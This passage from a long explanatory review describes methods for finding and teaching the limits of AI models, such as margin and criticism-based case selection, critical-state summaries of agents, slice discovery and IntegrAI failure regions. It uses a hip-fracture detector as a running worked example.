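| Takes over the region, right 40% of the time | 880 | 900 | 888 |
| Takes over the region and 180 further cases, right 75% of the time | 700 | 738 | 894 |

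The first three users score the same on error anticipation. The AI is right exactly half the time in the region, so predicting failure there scores no better than predicting success. If users in a study predicted only whether the AI would be right or wrong, the second user would appear to have learned nothing, although she makes 30 more correct decisions. Asking for probabilities would reveal the difference, because a user who knew the region would put the AI's chance of being right at 50% there and about 95% elsewhere.

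The second and third users rely on the AI equally, but the third makes 42 fewer correct decisions. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) uses two finer measures of reliance: how often a user switches to the AI's answer when her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and how often she keeps her first answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong. These measures reveal underreliance and overreliance, respectively, but they leave out cases where both answers are wrong.

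The table leaves out trust ratings because nothing in the example determines them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people's impressions of a language model changed with whether it had met their expectations and how confident they had become in their own ability, not with how well they did on the task. Beliefs can also change without a clear change in behaviour. The videos in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) changed what people believed about the mental capacities of language models but had no large effect on how often they went along with a model's answers. In Anthis and colleagues' study, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, without clearly lowering their bids.

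Team accuracy is the closest of the four measures to safety because it concerns the decisions people actually make. However, like any simple accuracy figure, it doesn't account for how serious each error is. Suppose all 100 of the AI's errors are missed fractures, and the 60 errors introduced by the user who applied the lesson beyond the region are all false alarms. She finds 45 of the 60 fractures the AI missed in the region and all nine it missed in the further cases. She makes 106 errors to the AI's 100, but only 46 of hers are missed fractures.

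If a missed fracture counts as 9 units of harm and a false alarm as 3, the total harm is 900 for the AI alone and 594 for her. The user who was right 75% of the time and kept to the region has the lowest total, 540, even though she misses 55 fractures. If the stretched lesson had led to missed fractures instead of false alarms, there would have been far more harm with the same 894 correct decisions. A study of safety therefore needs to count the serious errors that remain after the user has decided.

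## How are borderline, atypical and high-stakes cases selected?

A hospital that wants to show its doctors edge cases has to pick them from an archive of tens of thousands of X-rays. If it knows the correct answer for each one, it can list the model's errors. Often it doesn't know them all, or it also wants cases that the model got right, so it needs a score that ranks X-rays by how borderline they are, how unusual they are or how much is at stake.

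### Close calls and the margin

The simplest score for a borderline case is the margin:

m(x) = p₁(x) − p₂(x)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model assigns to its most likely and second most likely answers. To find borderline X-rays, the hospital computes m for each one and selects those with the smallest values. This method requires the model's probabilities but not the ground truth.

Suppose the hip detector makes four predictions. It has only two possible answers, so p₂ is always 1 − p₁.

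| Prediction | Confidence (p₁) | Margin | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.04 | Yes |
| B | 0.55 | 0.10 | No |
| C | 0.97 | 0.94 | No |
| D | 0.99 | 0.98 | Yes |

A rule that selects every case with a margin below 0.2 picks A and B, only one of which is an error. It misses C, the error a doctor is least likely to question.

Improving the model's calibration would not be enough to fix the margin rule. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 97% of the time when its confidence is 0.97. Gor and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated. But even a perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 outputs at 0.55 and 3,000 at 0.97 makes about 45 errors in the first group and 90 in the second, so a rule that selects only the first group would miss two-thirds of the errors.

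*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) mentions entropy as another way to measure confidence. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. With two answers it ranks cases exactly as the margin does, but with three or more the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 give a margin of 0.01 and an entropy of 1.07 bits, while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a margin of 0.10 and an entropy of 1.57 bits. The margin rule would select the first case, where two diagnoses are nearly tied, while an entropy rule would select the second, where the model has barely narrowed down the diagnosis. The first case is probably easier to learn from, because the doctor can see which two conditions the model confuses.

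### A borderline case that bears on the patient

The cases with the smallest margins in the archive may be irrelevant to the patient the doctor is seeing. In the 2000s, researchers in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves problems by retrieving similar past ones, looked for borderline cases related to a particular query. *Explanation Oriented Retrieval* (Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues, 2004) argued that the most similar past case is often not the most convincing one, and that a case between the query and the decision boundary may be better.

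Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, explain the idea with drink driving. To persuade a friend that he is over the legal limit, you could mention someone just like him who was over it, but someone of the same sex and weight who had drunk less and was still over would be a more persuasive example.

The 2004 method relied on an expert to draw a curve for every attribute and every class, showing how useful a given difference would be in an explanation. In a test that Cummins and Bridge describe, an expert preferred the case this method chose over the most similar case eight times out of nine. In the exception, a past case was identical to the query.

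Cummins and Bridge wanted to do without the curves. Their simplest version, Sim-Miss, takes three steps:

1. Predict the query's class, for example by a vote among the three most similar stored cases.
2. Find the nearest miss, the most similar stored case that belongs to the other class.
3. Among the stored cases in the query's class, choose the one most similar to the nearest miss.

Suppose a man has drunk 10 units of alcohol and the system predicts that he is over the limit. The archive has three people like him: one who drank 9 units and was over, one who drank 6 and was over, and one who drank 5 and was under. The most similar case is the person who drank 9. The nearest miss is the person who drank 5, so Sim-Miss returns the person who drank 6.

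This can fail if a class occupies several separate regions, because step 3 may then choose a case beyond the nearest miss. A second version, Global-Sim, requires the chosen case to be more similar to the query than the nearest miss is. A third, Attr-Sim, applies that test to each attribute separately and chooses the case that passes it on the most attributes. The nearest miss can also be a stray case on the query's side of the boundary, so Cummins and Bridge used only misses from the other side of the boundary in their experiments.

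They tested the methods on data from 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs, collected with a breathalyser on one evening in February 2005. Thirty staff and students from their department each chose the more convincing explanation in six pairs. The table gives each method's wins out of 90 appearances. It also shows how often, in a separate run, each method found no suitable case and fell back on the most similar case of the same class.

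| Method | Wins out of 90 | Fell back on the most similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's curves (2004) | 14 | 5% |
| Sim-Miss | 61 | 20% |
| Global-Sim | 36 | 41% |
| Attr-Sim | 57 | 24% |

Sim-Miss beat the expert's curves by 27 votes to 2, so people seem to find cases near the boundary convincing. But the participants saw only correct predictions, and Cummins and Bridge wanted to justify the system's answers rather than reveal its limits. If the hip detector wrongly returns "no fracture", the archive may well contain a more suspicious-looking hip that was intact, and showing the doctor that case would reassure her about a wrong answer.

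Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, added notes of caution when their system was uncertain. The notes appeared to damage users' confidence, which they treated as a problem. But some loss of confidence in an uncertain output may be appropriate for a doctor deciding whether to order another scan.

All these methods depend on how similarity is measured. If the analyst's measure gives most weight to a patient's age but the model relies mainly on bone texture, users will learn little about the model from the retrieved case. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, therefore derived the weights from the model's behaviour. They altered the query one feature at a time, ran the model on each altered copy and fitted a linear approximation to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to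 the query. They then searched for a similar training case, giving more weight to features with larger coefficients.

The weights have to be local because a feature's effect can change. The level of alcohol in the blood rises after someone stops drinking and then falls, so an extra hour can push the prediction either way. A later version, in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009), used local logistic regression, which suits a choice between classes.

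Researchers now usually call such cases semifactuals. A semifactual differs from the query but has the same outcome, as in "even if you had drunk 6 units, you would still be over the limit". The matching counterfactual is "if you had drunk 5, you would be under". Together they show roughly where the outcome changes.

Recent work has moved from counterfactuals that give one alternative value to counterfactuals that give a range. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared the two. Single values did not significantly increase reliance compared with no explanation. Ranges did, but only when participants could see all the feature values, and the added reliance is an improvement only if the model is right.

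### Atypical cases: distance, prototypes and criticisms

A simple way to find atypical inputs is to measure how far each one lies from the data the model learned from:

d(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest training inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors use such scores to raise warnings, but a developer can also sort an archive by score and show users the most atypical cases. This requires no labels, but the distance measure has to capture meaningful differences. Two X-rays can differ in most of their pixels just because one patient lay slightly to the left.

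*Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) takes its measure of similarity from the model itself, a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Two cases have high proximity if the trees tend to treat them alike. The outlier score of a case is then

outlier(x) = n / Σ prox(x, x′)²

where the sum runs over the n cases in its class. A case that resembles few others has a small sum and a high score. The researchers used the score to check a set of "critics", cases that representative examples fail to cover. As expected, the critics had higher outlier scores than the representative examples, most clearly in datasets on diabetes, blood alcohol and credit.

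*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, the best-known method for finding such cases. The method was designed to summarise large datasets. It first selects prototypes, which represent the data well, and then criticisms, which show what the prototypes leave out.

The method needs a kernel k(x, y), a function that returns a high number when two inputs are similar. It picks m prototypes z from n data points x so as to minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

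MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term penalises prototypes that resemble each other, and the second rewards prototypes that resemble the data. The last term doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) explains that the search starts with an empty list and keeps adding whichever point lowers MMD² the most.

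To find the criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

f(x) is x's average similarity to all the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. It is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. The method selects as criticisms the points where f is furthest from zero, with an extra term that favours variety.

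Suppose an archive holds 100 X-rays of four kinds, and the search has picked three prototypes with ordinary bones and one with arthritis. To keep the sums simple, let k be 1 for two X-rays of the same kind and 0 otherwise.

| Kind of X-ray | Share of archive | Share of prototypes | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bones | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Arthritis | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Paget's disease | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
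| Image stored upside down | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The first criticism is a patient with Paget's disease. The upside-down image scores lowest because there is only one. A distance score would tend to rank it above the Paget's cases, because it is far from everything else while each Paget's case has eight close neighbours. A Paget's case is more useful to the doctor because she will see more of them than upside-down images.

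The criticisms in a set of real photographs can reveal what most of the photographs have in common. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the criticisms for aeroplanes in a standard image collection were planes on white backgrounds or with unusual shapes, which suggests that most planes in the collection are airliners in the sky. A model trained on that collection might use the sky to recognise planes, but the criticisms alone can't show whether it does.

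Kim and colleagues also ran a small pilot study in which participants assigned a photo of an animal to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They had one of four aids: all the images, a random selection, prototypes alone, or the same number of images split between prototypes and criticisms.

| Aid | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
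| Prototypes | 75% | 1.04 |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |

The study had only four participants, a weakness Jitkrittum (2017) lists among the open questions in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, a set of slides about the paper. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points for prototypes alone and 20 with criticisms added, so we can conclude very little from the 12.5-point gap between them.

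*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) later found the opposite. People scored 53.18 with MMD-critic's prototypes alone and 50.64 with three prototypes and three criticisms. They scored highest, at 57.06, with examples chosen by an adversarial method, which makes small changes to an image to push the model towards a wrong answer. Images whose prediction stayed the same after ten such steps served as prototypes. Those whose prediction changed after one step served as criticisms, so these criticisms are borderline cases. The differences in score are modest, but it makes sense that examples chosen using the model would explain it better than examples chosen from the data alone.

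*SAMOSA* (2025) selects atypical training samples for people to label, so that a model learns more from each label. It likens these samples to MMD-critic's criticisms and suggests that seeing them might also help the labellers, but leaves that for future work.

### High-stakes moments for agents that act in sequence

A hip detector makes one decision per X-ray, so information about how serious an error would be has to come from outside the model. An agent that acts step by step, such as a program that drives a car or plays a game, often has its own estimate of what is at stake. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive rewards. They may learn a value Q(s, a), the expected total future reward for taking action a in situation s.

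Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used these values to pick short clips of an agent's behaviour. The importance of a situation, or state, is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

taken over all the available actions. If every action leads to much the same result, importance is near zero. If the best action leads to safety and the worst to disaster, it is high.

The algorithm runs the agent many times and keeps a list of the most important states so far. A new state replaces the least important one on the list if it is more important. The summary shows each state with the moments around it, because a single frame may be hard to interpret. In the experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulations of a Pac-Man game.

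Amir and Amir trained three AI players for different lengths of time, and the players averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. They then asked 40 people to watch summaries of two players at a time and choose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. Opening clips could mislead people badly, apparently because the best player took more risks early and looked reckless.

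The most important moments may all look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the variant raised the odds of telling the two weakest players apart by a factor of 4.2 compared with the basic version. When participants explained these choices, they often mentioned that the weakest player's summary included a clip of it being eaten, so seeing a failure helped them even though the algorithm doesn't select for failures.

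Participants couldn't always tell how good their judgement was. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used a slightly different formula. A state is critical if

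max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

so they compare the best action with an average one instead of the worst. The difference matters. Suppose a car has four possible actions with values of 10, 9, 9 and −20, the last being to swerve into a barrier. HIGHLIGHTS gives this state 30, and Huang and colleagues' formula gives it 8. In another state, only braking is safe, and the values are 10, −2, −2 and −2. The scores are now 12 and 9, so the two methods rank the states in opposite orders. Amir and Amir acknowledge the problem with their own formula, which is that an agent may never consider the worst action.

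If the values aren't available, Huang and colleagues suggest using the entropy of the agent's action choices. A state counts as critical when entropy is low, meaning the agent strongly prefers a few actions. This works only if training has encouraged the agent to act randomly when its choice hardly matters. Otherwise the agent may act predictably everywhere, which would make every state look critical.

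The user compares the agent's critical states with her own. If a car treats an empty crosswalk as critical, it has probably learned something wrong. If the car's list has nothing like a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and she considers that critical, she should be ready to take over in that situation. But to spot this second kind of mismatch, she has to notice what is missing from a short list, which people find difficult.

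In an experiment using the video game Pong, 72 participants saw sets of critical states with different flaws. Their trust fell sharply when the agent took a wrong action in a critical state, but didn't clearly fall when a critical state was missing from the set. Nearly half of those who saw the agent act correctly in situations like the critical test states would still have taken over from it in those test states.

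The main experiment used two driving programs, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. Their overall crash rates were close, at one crash every 700 time steps for the first and every 640 for the second, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Each of the sixty participants saw either ten critical states from each program, ten random states, or a minute of ordinary driving. Huang and colleagues then asked the participants how likely they would be to take control in various situations.

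Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse program than from the better one. They also tended to rate the better program as more trustworthy, but that difference wasn't significant. They were less likely than people in the other groups to take control from either program, so seeing critical states made them both more discriminating and more trusting. Whether that makes a passenger safer depends on how good the program is.

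Both methods miss dangers that the agent hasn't learned to recognize. If a car hasn't learned that pedestrians matter, it will assign similar values to braking and not braking, so the most dangerous moment in the archive will score close to zero. Amir and Amir suggest combining the values of several agents. A person could also specify how bad each outcome is, as Jin and colleagues' proposed risk threshold would require.

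### What has replaced the 2018 methods?

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats important and critical states as standard ways to summarise an agent, alongside newer work that looks for the states that most influenced its training. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) criticises both 2018 scores for ignoring what the user already believes. Someone who already expects a car to stop at red lights learns little from watching it do so, however critical the moment. The paper proposes using Bayesian inference to choose demonstrations instead.

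*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends summaries to teams of agents. Twenty participants rated the new summaries as slightly more complete than a baseline but no better in other respects.

A bigger change is to have a language model describe the agent in words. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into text and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise them. According to one summary, an agent avoided moving obstacles but sometimes made unnecessary turns when the obstacles were close together, a limit no single clip would make explicit. Six experts who checked the summaries mostly agreed with them, giving an average precision of 0.82 out of 1. But all the experts who reviewed one agent rejected a statement that it frequently checked for walls.

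In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought the written summary was better than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. But participants given text did no better than those given clips at matching a summary to the right agent. On one of the three questions, the text group was more confident but not significantly more accurate. A fluent description can be false, unlike a clip, and it may seem more informative than it is.

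### Which rule finds the confident error?

The hospital can apply the rules to its four predictions. Suppose that in A the detector found a faint fracture, and in B it raised a false alarm on an intact hip. In C it missed a fracture in an 85-year-old whose X-ray looks unremarkable. In D it found a badly displaced fracture in a patient with Paget's disease.

The margin rule selects A and B. A rule for atypical inputs selects D, which the model handled well. Neither rule selects C, because the image looks ordinary and the model's confidence is high. A rule that flags every "no fracture" output on a frail patient would include C, but it would also flag a great many correct outputs. Only a comparison with the ground truth shows that C is an error, and an estimate of the consequences then ranks it above B.

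| Selection rule | Limit it can reveal | Correct answers needed | Access to the model | Cost estimate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin | Where the output nearly changes | No | Probabilities | No |
| Stored case between query and boundary | How far the same answer extends | Yes, for stored cases | None, or the ability to run it on altered inputs | No |
| Distance or criticism | Kinds of input that the data or prototypes cover poorly | No | None, or its internal features | No |
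| Importance or critical state | Moments when the agent's choice matters most | No | Action values or probabilities | Supplied by the agent |
| Error with high risk | Costly mistakes | Yes | Outputs | Yes |

If the hospital can afford to establish the ground truth for only a few hundred X-rays, it should include a random sample of those with confident outputs. If it checked only the X-rays with small margins or unusual bones, it would never learn about C. Among 100 outputs at 0.97, there will be about three errors if the detector is calibrated, and more if it is overconfident.

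## How are failures grouped into patterns a person can learn?

Suppose the hospital has checked its archive against the correct diagnoses and found 100 errors by the hip detector. A doctor can't memorise 100 X-rays, and her next patient won't match any of them exactly. She needs to know what the errors have in common. She can't learn this from a single missed fracture, because the patient may have been 85, had Paget's disease and been lying slightly twisted on the table, and any of these could explain the miss.

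Somebody therefore has to find an error region, a group of similar inputs on which the model is wrong unusually often, and describe it in words as a failure pattern, such as "fractures in bone deformed by Paget's disease". The model has to be wrong unusually often on the cases the pattern describes, and the doctor has to be able to recognise the pattern in a new X-ray.

### Slice discovery

If the records list each patient's age, sex and illnesses, a program can try many combinations and report those with the highest error rates. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some models that detect collapsed lungs learned to look for a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often fail on patients without a drain, for whom a missed collapsed lung could be fatal. The program could miss this weakness because the records may not show which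 X-rays contain a drain.

Researchers call the search for such groups slice discovery, a slice being a group of examples that share some attribute. Domino works in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that images with similar content end up close together. The same model embeds text, so a photo of a snowy road lies near the words "a snowy road".
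2. **Slice.** A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings, similar correct answers and similar predictions. Errors of the same kind therefore tend to end up together.
3. **Describe.** The program uses the text embeddings to generate a description of each group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each problem had at least one known slice on which the model did badly. No earlier method found more than 23% of these slices. Domino found 36%, but still missed almost two-thirds.

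Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can make sense of the groups. They recruited 15 computer science students and showed them sets of 20 photos that had been given to a model that detects objects such as trains and broccoli. Some sets came from Domino, some from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random errors. For each set, the students described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then collected other photos that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

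| Source of the 20 photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each set, and for 75% of the sets from the two algorithms, at least one described a different pattern from the others. For one set, all three agreed that the model struggled with broccoli on pizza.

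A description that fitted the photos well was no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos were right 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' sets. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms look for errors. If the hip detector misses 20 of 400 fractures in patients with arthritis, an algorithm could return exactly those 20 X-rays. A doctor who saw only those would conclude that the detector fails on patients with arthritis, even though it finds 95% of their fractures.

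These students had all studied machine learning or worked with it, so lay users might do worse. Doctors looking at X-rays might do better, since they know which differences between patients matter.

Later methods link the groups more closely to verbal descriptions. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose failure patterns, then tests them statistically. *CB-SLICE* (2026) criticizes many older methods for finding groups without explaining what causes the errors, and works with models that base their predictions on named concepts.

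### How IntegrAI chooses its regions

Slice discovery analyzes only the model. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) also takes into account what people already do. In the group's earlier teaching study, only half of the participants wrote accurate lessons about where the AI failed. Their new algorithm, IntegrAI, finds the regions and describes them automatically. One task was to decide whether a blurred photo taken from a car contains a traffic light.

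For each photo, IntegrAI needs the correct answer, the AI's answer, a person's answer without the AI, and whether a person relied on the AI when it was available. Mozannar and colleagues had 25 people do the task with and without the AI, which gave them data on 400 photos. They then trained another model to predict how people would behave on the rest, so most of the "human behaviour" in the dataset is an estimate.

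**Drawing a region.** IntegrAI embeds each photo and adds the AI's answer to the list of numbers. A region has a centre c, a radius γ and a scaling vector w, which sets how much each number counts. A photo with embedding e and AI answer a belongs to the region if

‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ

The circle means multiplying the two lists number by number. Suppose each photo has only two numbers, the darkness of the scene and the amount of traffic. Let the centre be (2, 5), the scaling (1, 0.1) and the radius 1. A photo at (2.5, 9) differs from the centre by 0.5 and 4, which scale to 0.5 and 0.4, so its distance is about 0.64 and it falls inside the region. A photo at (3.5, 5) is 1.5 away and falls outside. The region contains scenes of similar darkness, and traffic has little effect on which photos fall inside. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, most of which have no simple meaning.

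**Measuring the gain.** Each region comes with a rule, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it". Its gain is the number of errors people would avoid by following the rule instead of their old habits:

G = Σ [loss under the old habit − loss under the new rule]

The sum is over the photos in the region, and the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Suppose a region has 100 photos. The AI is right on 55 of them, and people working alone would be right on 80, but people currently use the AI's answer on 60. If they choose those 60 without regard to who is right, they make 27 errors on them and 8 on the other 40, or 35 in all. If they ignored the AI, they would make 20 errors, so the gain is 15.

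If people already ignored the AI on these photos, the gain would be zero, so IntegrAI would leave the region out, however bad the AI was. Leaving out such regions saves users from unnecessary lessons, but a new user whose habits differ from those of the original 25 people may miss a warning she needs. IntegrAI can also select a region where the AI is very good but people don't trust it enough.

The loss can take values other than 0 and 1. For example, a hospital could count a missed fracture as three times as bad as a false alarm. Unlike Jin and colleagues' Risk function, this loss can't give more weight to a frail patient, because it depends only on the decision and the correct answer.

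Regions need size limits because one that is too small will rarely come up, and one that is too large may have no common theme. In one set of tests, Mozannar and colleagues required each region to hold between 1% and 20% of the data. They also required the same action to be best for at least 80% of the examples in a region, and the gain to be at least 2.

It is hard to search for the best position for a region because a photo is either inside the region or outside it, so a tiny shift of the centre often changes nothing. During the search, IntegrAI therefore scores membership on a smooth scale from 0 to 1 and turns most of the limits into penalties. It looks for the best region for each of the two rules and keeps the one with the larger gain. Before looking for the next region, it assumes that the user has learned this one, so a near-copy would add little.

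To describe a region, a language model reads captions of 15 examples from inside it and 5 from outside, then writes a sentence that distinguishes the two groups. The program embeds this sentence and finds the outside example that fits it best and the inside example that fits it worst. It adds the captions of these two counterexamples to the original set and asks the model for a new sentence.

One region contained highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the empty road, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The search then found an example outside the region, a city street at night full of cars. After two rounds, the description specified an uncongested highway. The outside examples matter most, since in another test the program described a set of photos containing apples as "fruit" without outside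 examples and as "apple" with them, while extra rounds improved the descriptions only slightly.

### How good are the regions and descriptions?

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether IntegrAI could recover regions they had built into simulated data. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. IntegrAI scored 0.17 on exam questions, 0.07 on everyday photos and 0.02 on the road photos. Domino scored 0.11, 0.04 and 0.05 on the same datasets. IntegrAI did better on the first two, but none of these scores is close to a good match.

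Many of the descriptions for the traffic-light task were also too vague to use. One region is described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which is true of almost any photo taken from a car. The descriptions for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, were mostly clearer, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience". Yet training with these regions improved people's decisions about traffic lights but not their answers to exam questions. Participants also saw examples from each region, which may have made up for the vague wording.

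### Which patterns are worth teaching?

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing patterns. Let G be the group of cases that fit a pattern, W the set of all cases the model gets wrong, and R the set it gets right. Then

coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ R|

Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of errors in the group divided by the number of correct answers there. A ratio of 0.5 means one case in three is wrong, and a ratio of 1 means half are.

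Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a developer is considering three patterns.

| Pattern | Errors | Correct | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient over 70 | 80 | 520 | 80% | 0.15 |
| Weakened bone | 60 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Weakened bone and a twisted hip | 5 | 1 | 5% | 5.00 |

Weakened bone is the best of the three patterns to teach. A doctor who distrusted the AI on everyone over 70 would be on guard for most of its errors, but she would also doubt 520 correct answers. The narrowest pattern is very reliable but would rarely help her.

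Stringham and colleagues chose 0.5 as the lowest error ratio worth teaching but say that the right threshold depends on the setting. In medicine it should probably be lower. The detector in the earlier example got 11 of 50 abnormal hips wrong. That is an error ratio of only 0.28, though it accounts for more than a third of the detector's 30 errors. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude this pattern, which the doctor clearly ought to know. Neither measure reflects how serious the errors are.

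They applied the threshold to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill each one requires, and to two parts of MMLU.

| Model and questions | Groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths | 5 (every subject) | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |

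Some patterns are worth teaching, but they may account for only a small share of a model's errors. A user who knew GPT-4o's one weak skill would still have no warning of 89% of its errors on MathCAMPS. Sorting the problems in other ways might reveal more patterns. The analysis also leaves out a skill with 0% accuracy to avoid skewing the results, although that weakness would be the easiest for users to learn.

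A pattern also needs the right breadth. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a test's questions into a tree of skills, with broad skills near the top and specific ones below. It reports a skill as a weakness only if the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold on that skill and on every sub-skill with enough questions. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic operations, *EvalTree* checks the sub-skills and may report only abstract algebra. A user can then keep relying on the model for basic operations.

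### Can programs find patterns that are known to exist?

Stringham and colleagues used the groups above the threshold as an answer key and tested four ways of finding them. The tests covered five models on MathCAMPS and GPT-3.5-turbo on the two parts of MMLU. Another language model, o3-mini, scored how well each known pattern matched the closest description a method had produced, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across all settings, including those where the methods also received the tested model's written reasoning.

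| Method | How it works | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Shows GPT-4o all the errors and asks what they have in common | 2.17 | 4.47 |
| D5 | Asks GPT-4o how the errors differ from the correct answers | 1.33 | 3.43 |
| IntegrAI | Finds regions in the embeddings and describes them | 2.40 | 3.25 |
| Mapper graphs | Links overlapping clusters of embeddings, merges those with many errors and describes them | 1.67 | 4.53 |

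Direct prompting, the simplest method, came close to 4 or exceeded it in several settings. IntegrAI never got above 3.25.

Stringham and colleagues checked descriptions by hand and found that those scoring 4 usually gave enough detail to teach, those scoring 3 often left out something essential, and those scoring 2 were too far off to be useful. One known weakness was multiplying and dividing with fractions. A description that scored 4 mentioned multiplication or division with a mix of fractions and whole numbers. One that scored 2 mentioned complex fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", which would teach a student to watch for the wrong operations.

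These scores are also averages, so a 3 could mean that every description was mediocre, or that half were perfect and half worthless. The test doesn't penalize extra patterns that aren't real, so a method could score well and still teach users several false lessons. The test also used IntegrAI only to find the AI's errors, leaving out the comparison with people's habits that IntegrAI was designed for.

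Stringham and colleagues suggest that poor descriptions may explain why training with IntegrAI didn't help people answer MMLU questions. That is possible, but IntegrAI had access to the subject names in that study, and most of its descriptions named a recognisable subject. The descriptions also seem to have been of some use, because people given them in Stringham and colleagues' own small study became better at anticipating the AI's errors.

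### Do newer models still fail in patterns?

GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and the Claude 3 models in these tests are now old, and their particular weaknesses are a poor guide to those of current systems. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in 12 language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, by generating new questions whose answers a program could verify. They compared successive GPT and Mistral models and found that the failures of newer versions fell into fewer, tighter clusters, often in specialist topics such as hyperfine splitting, a small effect in atomic physics.

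Fewer patterns are easier to remember, but most users will never ask about a topic as narrow as hyperfine splitting. The clustering also left between 32% and 51% of failures ungrouped for the five models with published figures.

ProbeLLM's descriptions can include where a cluster of failures stops, which addresses one weakness of the older methods. To describe each cluster, ProbeLLM gives a language model a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. Jin and colleagues' definition leaves out these pairs across the error boundary.

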